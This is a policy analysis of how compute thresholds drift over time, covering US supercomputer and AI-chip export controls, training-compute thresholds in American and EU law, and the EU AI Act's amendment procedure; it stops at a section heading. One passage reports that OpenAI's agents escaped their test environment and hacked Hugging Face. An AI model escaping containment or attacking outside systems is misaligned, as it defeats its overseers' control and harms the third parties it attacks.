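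The act also required officials to check on each of these computers after delivery. By early 2002 they were about 700 visits behind in China, partly because the Chinese government controlled the schedule. A Commerce official testified that the backlog included computers that were no longer advanced enough to need a licence.

### The reasons given for each increase

GAO reviewed these increases and repeatedly found the reasons inadequate. The 1996 increase relied on a Stanford University study, which concluded that computers of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were already impossible to control and that those of 7,000 soon would be. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) found no empirical evidence for this conclusion. Nobody had assessed what China or Russia could do with the computers. Officials couldn't explain why they had set a separate level of 2,000 MTOPS for military buyers, well below what the study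 considered controllable. By then, Congress had put the same number into the 1998 act.

The act's reporting requirement did not help much. The President's report of August 2000 mentioned 22 military uses of computers, although a study for the Defense and Commerce Departments had identified 172 that ran on machines of up to 28,000 MTOPS. In 2001, GAO judged that the increase to 85,000 MTOPS was also inadequately justified.

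The increase to 190,000 MTOPS began with a letter from a coalition of computer companies, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (2002). The President's report predicted that servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors would be widely available by early 2002, and named ten companies that would make them. GAO contacted all ten and found that only one, Unisys, was doing so. Defense officials said the market and what the government believed it could control had determined the level. Computers at or below that level could handle 98% of the Defense Department's computing needs, so it is hard to see the new threshold as a limit on militarily useful machines.

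The Commerce Department replied that a proposal by most Wassenaar members to drop the controls had also prompted its review. The State Department accepted that the report had gaps but thought its conclusion was right, because engineers could cluster ordinary computers to do the work of a controlled machine.

GAO had helped to make that case in 2000, when it called the controls ineffective because clusters of freely available parts had reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the licensing level. Refusing to sell a single fast computer to a buyer in China achieved less if that buyer could build such a cluster. But clusters were harder to run and suited some problems badly, and a Defense Department analysis in 2001 found that they did not match stand-alone machines. GAO showed convincingly that officials had not done the analysis the law required, but it did not show that a lower threshold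 would have kept much computing power away from China.

### Replacing MTOPS

MTOPS had technical faults that a higher threshold could not fix. The rating depended heavily on a processor's clock rate and ignored how quickly the processor could fetch data from memory. It also counted arithmetic on short numbers, which cheap processors could by then do very quickly to handle video and sound. This exaggerated their usefulness for scientific work by as much as a factor of two, according to *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls. Clusters added two more problems. Multiplying one machine's rating by the number of machines ignores the time they spend exchanging results, and a rule about single machines does not stop a buyer from linking many of them.

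Officials knew about these problems for years. The 1995 Stanford study described MTOPS as a poor benchmark. Experts at a Defense Department meeting in December 1997 still found it workable for single processors, but advised the government to reconsider any such measure every two years. By 2000, government and industry experts agreed that MTOPS was outdated.

The 1998 act was one reason for the delay. In December 2001 the European Union proposed that Wassenaar members stop using MTOPS to control computers. The United States refused, and the Commerce Department later said this was partly because the act required MTOPS. The department told GAO that replacing the metric would need a new law. In May 2003 the House of Representatives voted 217 to 207 against repealing the act's computer provisions.

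Finding a successor was also difficult. Industry representatives doubted that companies would ever agree on a benchmark test, and thought designers would find ways around any test the government chose. Counting processors would have been simpler, but nobody agreed on what counted as a processor. Some experts suggested setting the threshold relative to the current frontier, by requiring a licence for any computer fast enough to join a public list of the world's 500 most powerful. Such a threshold would have risen with the technology without anyone having to revise it. An official objected that a similar idea, based on sales figures, had nothing to do with national security.

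The government eventually chose adjusted peak performance (APP), and Wassenaar members agreed to it in December 2005. For a computer with one type of processor, it amounts to:

APP = weight × peak speed in trillions of 64-bit floating-point operations per second

The weight is 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to many numbers at once and were typical of specialised supercomputers, and 0.3 for others. A licence became necessary for scores above 0.75. A vector machine with a peak speed of 1 trillion operations per second scores 0.9 and needs a licence, while an ordinary machine with the same peak speed scores 0.3 and would need one only if it were more than two and a half times as fast. The bureau chose the weights to roughly reflect how the two kinds of machine performed on real problems.

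In 2002 the State Department told GAO that a similar measure, "adjusted Gflops", had the same problems as MTOPS, would favour some manufacturers and would be unacceptable to Wassenaar members. Those members adopted a measure of this kind three years later. The legal obstacle was also weaker than the Commerce Department had claimed, or at least nobody enforced it. The amended text of section 1211 still specifies MTOPS, but President Bush reported the new level to Congress in February 2006 through the procedure for changing the old one, and the rule took effect in April.

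The new metric was better targeted, but like the old one, it rated machines individually, so it did not solve the problem of clusters. By then, the metric affected few applications. The bureau expected applications for high-performance computers to fall by about 90% over six months, a drop of six applications.

Some old numbers had remained in the rules through every earlier revision. One provision still exempted computers of up to 500 MTOPS from a requirement to notify Congress, although officials had lifted national security controls on such slow machines in 1998. The bureau admitted that it had "repeatedly overlooked" this figure, and removed it. It kept another old level, 6 MTOPS, for exports to countries that the United States considered sponsors of terrorism. This was roughly the speed of the Intel 386, a 1985 processor. Officials calculated the chip's score under the new formula, rounded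 it up, and wrote 0.00001 weighted teraflops into the regulations. Some of the rules for chips also continued to use MTOPS.

### Chips designed to fit the rules

In October 2022 the bureau restricted exports of AI chips to China, requiring a licence only if a chip reached two thresholds. The first was a processing score of 4,800, calculated by multiplying the number of operations per second, in trillions, by the length in bits of the numbers involved. Nvidia's A100 scores 4,992 whether it is measured at 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers or 624 trillion on 8-bit numbers. The second threshold was a speed of 600 gigabytes per second for exchanging data with other chips, which matters because developers train large models on thousands of chips at once.

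Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, which calculated as fast as the A100 but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes per second. It later sold them the H800, a version of its faster H100 that was also limited in how fast it exchanged data. Nvidia could legally export both without a licence because they fell below one of the two thresholds. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s.

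In October 2023 the bureau dropped the threshold for data exchange and relied on the processing score, now called total processing performance (TPP). For the H100:

1,979 trillion operations per second × 8 bits ≈ 15,800

That is more than three times the threshold of 4,800. The H800 scored about the same, so it now needed a licence, as did the A800.

The bureau also added performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. Without it, a manufacturer could have split one powerful chip into several small ones, each below 4,800, for the buyer to link together. Clusters had posed the same problem earlier, and the bureau now tried to address it in the metric. Under the new rule, a chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 needed a licence if its density was at least 5.92. A chip with a TPP of 4,000 and an area of 400 square millimetres would be below the 4,800 threshold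 but would still need a licence, because its density is 10.

Nvidia then designed the H20, with a TPP of about 2,370, just below the 2,400 at which a further set of thresholds began for slower chips of its density. The H20 had fast memory, which made it good at running trained models. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China anyway, but a few months later the government began to approve sales.

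In January 2025 the bureau also issued a short-lived rule that extended export controls to the weights of some AI models, with a threshold of 10^26 operations. A year later it relaxed its policy on chips for China, replacing a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200, which has the same TPP as the H100, qualified. Exporters still needed a licence for chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, but a chip with more than three times that TPP could now have a fair chance of approval.

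### Why officials could keep revising

The Commerce Department could make most of these changes by publishing a rule. American law exempts military and foreign affairs from the usual public comment period, and the 2006 rule took effect the day it was published. Other departments advised, and Wassenaar members had to agree on the common list, but the United States could raise its own limit before they did. In 2002 it let its companies sell computers of up to 190,000 MTOPS without a licence while the common level was still 28,000. GAO noted that this gave American exporters an advantage over foreign competitors, and State Department officials worried it would make later agreements harder to reach.

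Industry pressure helps explain why the MTOPS threshold moved much more easily than the metric. A higher threshold let every manufacturer sell more, so they could all ask for it together, whereas a new formula would help some companies' designs and hurt others'. The same pressure probably explains why the threshold only went up. But the 2023 chip rule was stricter, against the interests of the largest chip company, so a regulator with this much freedom can also tighten a threshold when it believes companies are designing around it.

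Delays in raising the MTOPS threshold added paperwork and slowed sales, but probably prevented few of them. In 2001, the Commerce Department received only 16 applications for computers at or above 85,000 MTOPS and approved 15. Because the government kept using MTOPS until 2006, officials spent their time on ordinary servers while the formula underrated the specialised machines they most wanted to control. The gap in the 2022 chip rule lasted only a year, but Chinese companies kept the chips they bought in that time.

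## How a fixed training-compute threshold drifts over time

American officials kept raising the export threshold for computers because ordinary machines kept reaching it. A fixed threshold on training compute has the same problem, since developers use more compute for training each year and more models cross it. But as methods improve, models as capable as the ones lawmakers had in mind can also fall below the threshold.

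### The case for compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler valued training compute for being cheap to calculate, known in advance and open to outside checks. None of this would help a regulator if compute had little to do with what a model can do. The connection comes from scaling laws, which relate the compute used in training to the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found roughly this pattern:

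loss ∝ compute^(−0.05)

Ten times as much compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), a cut of about 11%. Lower loss has tended to bring broader abilities. A more capable model can do more damage if misused, and its failures matter more because more people rely on it. But compute predicts loss best, abilities less well, and harm least well.

Heim and Koessler also thought training compute was a hard metric to cheat. A developer who trains with less compute to stay under a threshold will generally get a weaker and probably less dangerous model. The 2022 chip rule was easier to get around, because Nvidia could slow the A800's data exchange without reducing its calculating speed. Heim and Koessler knew that better methods would weaken the link between compute and risk, but they expected this to happen gradually.

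The threshold was meant to identify models for regulators and to make companies spend enough on finding out how dangerous their models were. It could also trigger precautions, as long as companies could drop any that proved unnecessary.

### More models cross the threshold

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models a fixed threshold would cover. They projected the total compute developers would use for training each year, estimated from past data how developers would divide it between large and small runs, and counted the runs above each threshold. They expected 103 to 306 models above 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold, by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 above 10^26 FLOP, the US threshold (both are 90% ranges). They also expected the number of new models above each threshold to grow every year.

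More models exceed a fixed threshold over time because the largest training runs have been growing quickly. Heim and Koessler put that growth at about fourfold a year. At that rate, a threshold set at the size of today's largest run would be a quarter of the largest run next year and a sixty-fourth after three years. Models from smaller companies, and the leading companies' second-rank models, would increasingly exceed it.

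Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks large models, projected that the number of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP would rise from about 10 by 2026 to more than 200 by 2030. It concluded that regulators would have to cope with many models or raise the threshold over time.

Kumar and Manning also tried a relative threshold, which covers any model trained with at least a tenth as much compute as the largest run so far. Their median forecast for the number of new models covered stayed between 14 and 16 a year from 2025 to 2028. An office with enough staff to examine 15 models a year could keep up with that, but would fall behind under either fixed threshold.

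Forecasts of this kind rely on estimates of past training runs, which companies mostly keep secret, and assume that developers will keep dividing their compute much as before. Anthropic's spending gives reason to be cautious about that assumption. Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Its annual rate of spending grew about ninetyfold, yet most of the models it released in 2026 were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP. Much of the money presumably went to serving customers and running experiments, so a company's total spending is a poor guide to the size of any one training run.

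### Capable models fall below it

If methods improve by a factor of g each year, the compute needed to reach a fixed level of ability after t years is:

compute needed = compute needed at the start ÷ g^t

Estimating g is the difficult part. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put models' results on many tests onto one scale and estimated a gain of about six times a year. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, got a much lower figure by training small models on different combinations of published model recipes and public collections of training text, using one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient over the period, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. Together, that is a gain of 44 times in six years, or about 1.9 times a year.

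The table applies both rates, and one in between, to an ability that would have taken 10^26 FLOP in late 2023.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Compute needed in late 2026 | Time until 10^25 is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 6 times | 4.6 × 10^23 | 1.3 years |
| 3 times | 3.7 × 10^24 | 2.1 years |
| 1.9 times | 1.5 × 10^25 | 3.6 years |

At the fastest rate, a training run that would have needed about 530,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips running at full speed for a week in 2023 would need only about 2,500 three years later. A modest company could rent that many. At the slowest rate, it would still need about 80,000.

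The three estimates for late 2026 differ by a factor of about thirty, and there are reasons to doubt both the lowest and the highest. Patel and Han's largest runs used 10^19 FLOP, a ten-millionth of the American threshold, and their recipes include only methods that developers had made public. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that some improvements help little in small runs but a great deal in large ones, so small experiments could understate progress at the frontier. In a hypothetical example, one technique saves about a tenth of the compute in a run of 10^20 FLOP and three quarters of it in a run of 10^25. The highest estimate depends on benchmark scores, which also rise when developers improve a model after its main training run or let it work for longer on each question. Any single rate also averages over companies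 whose methods differ.

Even at the slowest of the three rates, the American threshold already excludes models as capable as those it would have covered in 2023.

A relative threshold makes this drift worse. If the largest run grows fourfold a year, a threshold tied to it rises 64-fold in three years. At Ho and colleagues' rate, the compute needed for a given ability falls 216-fold over the same period. A model that only just met the threshold at the start could then be matched with about 1/14,000 of the compute needed to meet the new one. A relative threshold may still suit a regulator who worries mainly about new abilities that nobody has yet learned to defend against. It is much less suitable for limiting help with biological weapons, because that help is just as dangerous when a model needs less compute to provide it.

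### Anthropic's disclosure

In December 2026, Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, two of the scientists behind the 2020 scaling laws who later helped found Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave an example of how far this drift had gone. Kaplan (2026) wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used under 10^26 FLOP, and that public estimates had typically been too high. He credited better algorithms with most of the recent growth in ability, but still called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

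McCandlish said that compute tracks the advance of the frontier less closely than people expected, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology news site IT之家. As AI does more of the research on algorithms, models' abilities could grow faster even if training runs barely get larger. He therefore wanted regulators to consider what models can do and how much AI is speeding up research, as well as the size of individual training runs.

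He also said that relying on the 10^26 threshold had left one serious incident outside the rules. OpenAI's agents had escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The state said the hack did not meet the law's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The compute threshold may be only part of the reason, because the law also limits which kinds of incident a company must report.

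According to McCandlish, Anthropic had called 10^26 a starting point when it supported the California law, and had recommended 10^25 for large developers since June 2026. He expected the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because he believed Anthropic trained its models more efficiently and so had more of them between the two thresholds. This was a guess, since he had no access to other companies' training data. If he is right, a fixed threshold favours the most efficient developers, and Anthropic was asking to give up that advantage.

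The "most" in the disclosure allows for a substantial minority of models above 10^26 FLOP, and Anthropic did not name any. In a LessWrong reply to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, Vladimir Nesov wrote that Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's strongest lines of models, could well be above the threshold, and probably Opus 5.5 too. By Nesov's rough calculation, if the first Fable model took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and newer methods are three times as efficient, rebuilding it would still take 10^26. Both inputs are guesses, but the American threshold may still cover the strongest models for now.

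Kaplan's statement also covers only released models. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) points out that his charts include three internal models, from August, September and November 2026. The November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the strongest model Anthropic had released. The amount of compute each of the three used is unknown.

### Reinforcement learning

Models are first trained to predict text. In a later stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as writing a program or solving a physics problem, and the developer adjusts it to make successful attempts more likely. Heim and Koessler cited estimates that improvements made after the first stage could raise performance as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. A model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP might therefore perform like one trained with 10^26 or more. Yet fine-tuning, one source of such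 gains, usually added very little to the training compute. The largest increase they knew of, apart from a small robotics model, was about 14%.

Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, makes a more recent comparison between OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later model o3. The two had about the same loss after the first stage of training, but they scored 127 and 149 for overall ability, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Epoch AI reports in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* that the best score on its index of abilities has risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. Epoch notes that the change roughly coincides with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and with developers' growing interest in reinforcement learning. The timing suggests that reinforcement learning contributed,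 but it can't separate that effect from the effect of other improvements.

These results weaken Heim and Koessler's advice to count only the first stage. The choice hardly mattered in 2024, when the later stages used a negligible share of training compute. But suppose a developer now uses 8 × 10^25 FLOP for the first stage and 4 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning. The model exceeds the American threshold only if regulators count both stages. Counting only the first would also give developers a reason to shift training into reinforcement learning.

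Counting all training compute doesn't fully restore the link between compute and ability, because an operation spent on reinforcement learning may add more or less ability than one spent on predicting text. Two models with the same total can therefore differ widely in ability. Anthropic's compute figures already include reinforcement learning, according to backslashN's account of a clarification by McCandlish, and some of its frontier models were still below 10^26 operations.

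In *The Limits of Thresholds*, the AI company Cohere lists uncertainty about how to count FLOP among its objections to compute thresholds. One difficulty is that operations can use numbers of different lengths. Older chips run about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, and Nvidia's new Rubin chips run 4.4 times as many, by Nesov's account. A developer that switched from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers on Rubin chips could run 4.4 times as many operations in the same time, and might cross a threshold without training a much better model. The American chip rules adjust for this by multiplying operations by the length of the numbers, but the AI thresholds count every operation the same.

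### Compute spent while a model runs

Training compute also leaves out inference compute, the operations a model performs each time somebody uses it. Producing one token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter, so a model with 70 billion parameters uses about 1.4 × 10^11 FLOP per token and about 7 × 10^13 FLOP for a 500-token answer. If the model first generates 50,000 tokens of reasoning, it uses about a hundred times as much inference compute and often answers hard questions much better, but its training compute stays the same.

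Users can also buy ability by letting a model try repeatedly. Suppose it solves a programming task in 10% of attempts, and a test program can recognise a correct solution. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 20 is:

1 − 0.9^20 ≈ 88%

A model's useful ability is no longer fixed when its training ends. Someone with a large budget may get results from it that its developer never saw in testing. Training still sets much of what a model can do, because a model that succeeds on 0.01% of attempts would have only about a 0.2% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts.

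A regulator could try to add inference compute to the metric, but nobody knows before a model's release how much compute will go into running it. Training compute was attractive as a metric because a developer can estimate it in advance, and the combined figure would lose that advantage.

### What a filter can afford to miss

Defenders of compute thresholds can answer much of this criticism by noting that they intended the thresholds as a first filter, which only has to pick out models for closer testing. The tests can then clear the harmless ones.

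This is a good answer to the growing number of models. Testing a harmless model wastes some money and staff time, but a regulator can limit the waste by starting with a short test or raising the threshold. Cohere worries that regulators will scrutinize models that are no more dangerous than those below the threshold. That is a reasonable complaint about cost, though Cohere would bear some of the cost itself.

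Follow-up testing is a much weaker remedy for a compute threshold's mistakes when capable models fall below the threshold, because those models are never tested. In 2024 a regulator could reasonably assume that the most capable models had also used the most compute. By 2026 Anthropic had released frontier models that an American regulator relying on compute alone would have had no reason to examine.

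Heim and Koessler advised regulators to update compute thresholds and add other metrics as scaling laws became less reliable. Capability tests could help identify the most capable models, and user numbers could help identify the most widely used. They also discussed effective compute, which adjusts the operation count for better training methods. If training efficiency improved sixfold a year, a run of 5 × 10^23 FLOP in late 2026 would count as about 10^26 FLOP in 2023 terms. But a regulator would first have to settle on a rate of progress, and a developer could reasonably dispute it because estimates differ widely.

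The defence also depends on people using the threshold only as a filter. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, points out that courts and regulators might treat training compute as a proxy for risk even under laws that set no compute threshold. A judge who took a figure below 10^26 as a sign that a model was safe would be relying on the number for far more than Heim and Koessler did.

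Lowering the American threshold to 10^25, as Anthropic proposes for large developers, would bring many of the missed models back under the rules. It would also roughly double the number of models covered by the end of 2028, according to Kumar and Manning's forecast, before accounting for any exemption for small developers. The change would offset about 15 months of improvement in methods if progress is sixfold a year, or about two years if it is threefold.

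## The European Union's 10^25 threshold

A company that uses more than 10^25 FLOP to train an AI model and sells it in the European Union must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive. It must also test the model for serious risks, work to reduce them, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The EU's AI Act lets the Commission change this threshold without a new law, a power similar to the adjustment procedure in the ozone treaty.

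### A number from the end of the negotiations

The Commission's original April 2021 draft regulated AI mainly by use, such as screening job applicants. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, added the chapter on general-purpose models such as those behind chatbots.

In late 2023, Parliament wanted the AI Act to set binding rules for all general-purpose models, whatever their size, while France, Germany and Italy preferred codes of conduct. The December compromise put light duties on all such models and heavier duties on those with "systemic risk", so the law needed a way to identify those models.

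The negotiators met in private, and it is not clear who proposed 10^25. A draft reproduced in Algolia's *Article 52a* already included both the number and a power to change it. The Commission said at the time that the threshold covered the most advanced models, OpenAI's GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini. No European company was known to have used that much computation to train a model, so the heavier duties fell on American companies first. This suited governments that wanted to protect European developers, but it doesn't show that they chose the number for that reason.

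*Recital 111*, one of the Act's explanatory notes, describes training compute as "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities" and 10^25 as an "initial threshold". It says the threshold should change as algorithms and hardware improve, and that regulators should add tests of what models can do.

### A fixed number for a moving standard

The Act applies the heavier duties to models with "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The European Commission's text of *Article 51* presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has such capabilities. This number does not rise as the best models improve, although the standard it represents does.

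*Article 52* requires a company to notify the European Commission within two weeks after a model crosses the threshold or the company learns that it will. Because developers plan their computing budgets in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate the total compute before the main training run starts.

The company can argue in its notification that the model is an exception. For example, if it plans a run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP when the leading models use twenty times as much, it could submit forecast test results showing that its model will be far behind them. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) put the burden of proof on the company, which has to meet its duties while the Commission decides. The company can't base this argument on its safeguards, because the Commission regards a dangerous ability as a systemic risk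 even if the company plans to block misuse.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. Annex XIII lists what it must consider: the model's parameters, training data, compute, types of input and output, test results, and numbers of business and private users. A model counts as having a high impact on the EU market if at least 10,000 registered businesses in the EU have access to it. After six months, a company with new reasons can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation. Article 52 gives no similar right to companies whose models qualified through the threshold, so a model might keep its status even after much better ones are released.

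These two procedures correct opposite mistakes, but probably not equally well. A company has good reason to tell the Commission that its model is harmless despite exceeding the threshold, but little reason to report a dangerous model below it, so the Commission has to find such models itself.

The text of the Act depends less on compute than the Commission's guidelines do. Article 51 covers any model with high-impact capabilities, and Article 52 requires its developer to notify the Commission. But under the guidelines, until the Commission adopts other criteria, only crossing 10^25 FLOP or making a large enough modification to a model that already has high-impact capabilities triggers that duty. A developer whose frontier model needed only 8 × 10^24 FLOP therefore doesn't have to notify the Commission and can wait for it to act first.

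### What the 2025 guidelines added

The Commission published its guidelines in July 2025, two weeks before the duties began to apply. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

They introduced a second, much lower threshold. A model generally counts as general-purpose, and so falls under the lighter duties, if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The Commission started from a recital that mentions models with at least a billion parameters, then estimated the compute behind eight models of roughly that size. For one with 1.7 billion parameters and 36 trillion training tokens:

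6 × (1.7 × 10^9) × (3.6 × 10^13) ≈ 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP

The eight estimates ranged from 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23. The Commission had proposed a different value in its consultation that spring, but changed it after deciding that some of its examples were academic models that the Act was not meant to cover. The final value is only indicative. A model that can do nothing but transcribe speech is not general-purpose, even if its training took 10^24 FLOP.

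Under another rule, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a developer's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. For the model in the earlier example, with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, that means training it on more than 5 trillion further tokens. The Commission made this threshold relative because the same amount of new data takes more compute on a larger model, so a fixed threshold would have been stricter for companies that modify large models. It acknowledged that few modifications were big enough to qualify.

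If the company can't find out or estimate the original's compute, the guidelines substitute a third of 10^25 for models with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for others. A company that knows the original took 10^26 FLOP can use up to 3.3 × 10^25 on its modification, while one that doesn't know has to stay below 3.3 × 10^24. Developers rarely publish these figures, so companies that modify their models may face a stricter limit.

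The guidelines also explain which operations count towards 10^25. The general rule is to include all compute that contributes to the model's abilities.

| Counts | Does not count |
|---|---|
| The main training run and later fine-tuning | Safety tests and other evaluations |
| Generating private synthetic data, including discarded samples | Generating synthetic data that is publicly available |
| Training other models whose weights the developer merges into this one | Training a larger model that this one learns to imitate |
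| | Training separate models that score its answers |
| | Failed experiments and exploratory research |

How training compute is counted matters near the threshold. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* notes that estimates of training compute usually cover only the final pre-training run, so a model that outsiders place slightly below 10^25 FLOP may be above it by the EU's count. Companies may also report estimates with a 30% margin of error, so a model reported at 9 × 10^24 FLOP could have taken 1.17 × 10^25.

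The largest gap is probably distillation, in which a small model is trained to imitate a larger one. Suppose a company spends 10^26 FLOP training a large model and uses it to generate a trillion tokens of training text. If the large model has 500 billion parameters, generating the text takes about 10^24 FLOP. Training a model with 30 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, including that text, takes another 1.8 × 10^24. The small model's total is 2.8 × 10^24, well below the threshold, although it was trained partly on the output of a model far above it. The Commission might still treat the two as one model, since the guidelines count a company's later work on a model as part of the original.

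### How the Commission can change the number

Most of the Act can change only through the ordinary legislative process, but the threshold is an exception (European Commission, 2025). Under Article 51(3), the Commission is to adopt delegated acts, which are regulations made under authority from the legislature, to amend the thresholds and add benchmarks "when necessary". The law firm Pinsent Masons reads this as a statutory duty, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* likewise states that the Commission "must adjust this threshold when necessary". But the Act sets no date for a review, and the Commission decides what is necessary.

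*Article 97* sets out the procedure. The Commission first consults experts from the member states, then sends the finished act to Parliament and the Council. They have three months to object, and either can extend this by another three. If neither objects, the act takes effect. Under the EU's treaties, an objection from Parliament needs a majority of all its members, so absences help the act pass. An objection from the Council needs a qualified majority. Neither body can rewrite the act, but either can block it alone or revoke the Commission's power. That power runs for five years from August 2024 and renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council opposes the renewal.

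Changing the EU threshold by delegated act is easier than making a contested adjustment to the ozone treaty, which needs at least a two-thirds majority. In the EU, supporters of a new threshold only have to prevent a majority against it. However, any party to the ozone treaty can propose an adjustment, whereas only the Commission can adopt a delegated act.

### Two years without a revision

In late 2024 the European Commission said in *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) that it could change the threshold or add others, and promised to draw on work by its Joint Research Centre. The centre set up a pool of experts to advise on classifying models. It also published an outside study by Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025), *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, on how widely people use a model rather than how much compute went into it.

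By April 2026, experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but it had not committed to doing so. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that tens of models were expected to cross the threshold within months.

Lawmakers then had a chance to change the number themselves when they amended the Act through the "digital omnibus", which FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) dates to 8 July 2026. The omnibus mainly dealt with problems in implementing the Act. It postponed rules for high-risk AI, partly because the technical standards were late, but did not change Article 51. The Act's consolidated text of 27 July still has 10^25. A delegated act adopted after that date would normally have taken effect no earlier than the end of October.

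The rules for AI models became enforceable on 2 August 2026, as Euronews reported in *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). The Commission can now fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

It is unclear how many models companies have notified to the Commission, or whether the Commission has designated any below the threshold. Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets. The numbers of notifications and designations would help in judging whether the threshold covers too many models, and whether designation makes up for the ones it misses.

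### Raise it or lower it?

The Act's wording supports a higher threshold, because the Act targets the most advanced models and many models that now exceed 10^25 are no longer among them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites a recommendation by Erben and colleagues to raise the threshold to 10^26 and review it periodically.

Anthropic's disclosure about its training compute makes that advice look riskier. With a threshold of 10^26, the EU would no longer presume that most of Anthropic's 2026 models, including some at the frontier, had high-impact capabilities, unless the EU's broader way of counting compute put them above the threshold. The current threshold probably still covers many of them. If the Commission raises it, adding a capability benchmark at the same time would be safer, so that developers still have to notify the Commission of efficiently trained frontier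 models.

Article 51(3) allows the Commission to add a benchmark based on model tests, which would probably improve the law more than any new compute threshold. But a benchmark would be harder to write. The Commission would have to choose tests that developers can't easily train their models to pass or fail, and replace them as models improve. Companies would also know less in advance about whether the heavier duties would apply to them.

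### Which parts are easy to change

In the EU, the metric's parameters are easier to revise than the threshold's value. The Commission can change how companies count distillation or synthetic data by amending its own guidelines, without asking Parliament or the Council, as long as it stays within the Act and its recitals. Changing the threshold's value requires a delegated act and a wait of three to six months. The Commission can also use delegated acts to add benchmarks and update the criteria in Annex XIII.

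Removing training compute from the Act would almost certainly need new legislation. Article 51(3) allows the Commission to amend thresholds and supplement benchmarks but doesn't mention deleting the metric, and the EU's treaties allow delegated acts to change only "non-essential" parts of a law. New legislation could be faster than the original Act, which took more than three years. The omnibus became law within eight months of the Commission proposing it in November 2025.

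So far, little of the law depends on the 10^25 figure. Most of the heavier duties refer to models with systemic risk, whatever threshold identifies them. If the threshold changed, the guidelines' fallback for modified models would change automatically, but the 10^23 line would not, because the Commission derived it separately.

Companies have more invested in the 10^25 threshold. The European Commission reports that most of the relevant developers have signed its code of practice, which describes how they can meet their duties. The code matters more because, as of October 2026, the Commission had not requested any technical standards for general-purpose models. The Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that companies that follow the code must assign people to oversee and manage risks, support and monitor that work, and check that it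 is effective. They must also give those people enough staff, money, information and computing power.

Raising the threshold would spare some companies much of this work, and lowering it would make others start. Developers who publish their models under open licences have another reason to want a higher threshold, because they lose their exemption from some documentation duties when a model has systemic risk. If the Commission proposes a change, companies will probably press for a higher number, as computer makers did with the American export threshold.

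It is too early to call the EU's threshold locked in. The Commission has had the power to change it for only about two years and to enforce it for four months, and there are serious arguments for both raising and lowering it. But 10^25 stays in force by default, and the Act gives nobody except the Commission a quick way to change it.

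## The 10^26 threshold in American law

The EU put its threshold in one law and gave one institution a quick way to change it. The United States has no comparable federal law. The American threshold of 10^26 operations first appeared in an executive order, and officials and legislators then copied it into an export rule, a California bill and state laws. As they did so, the power to change it moved from agencies towards legislatures.

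### A placeholder in an executive order

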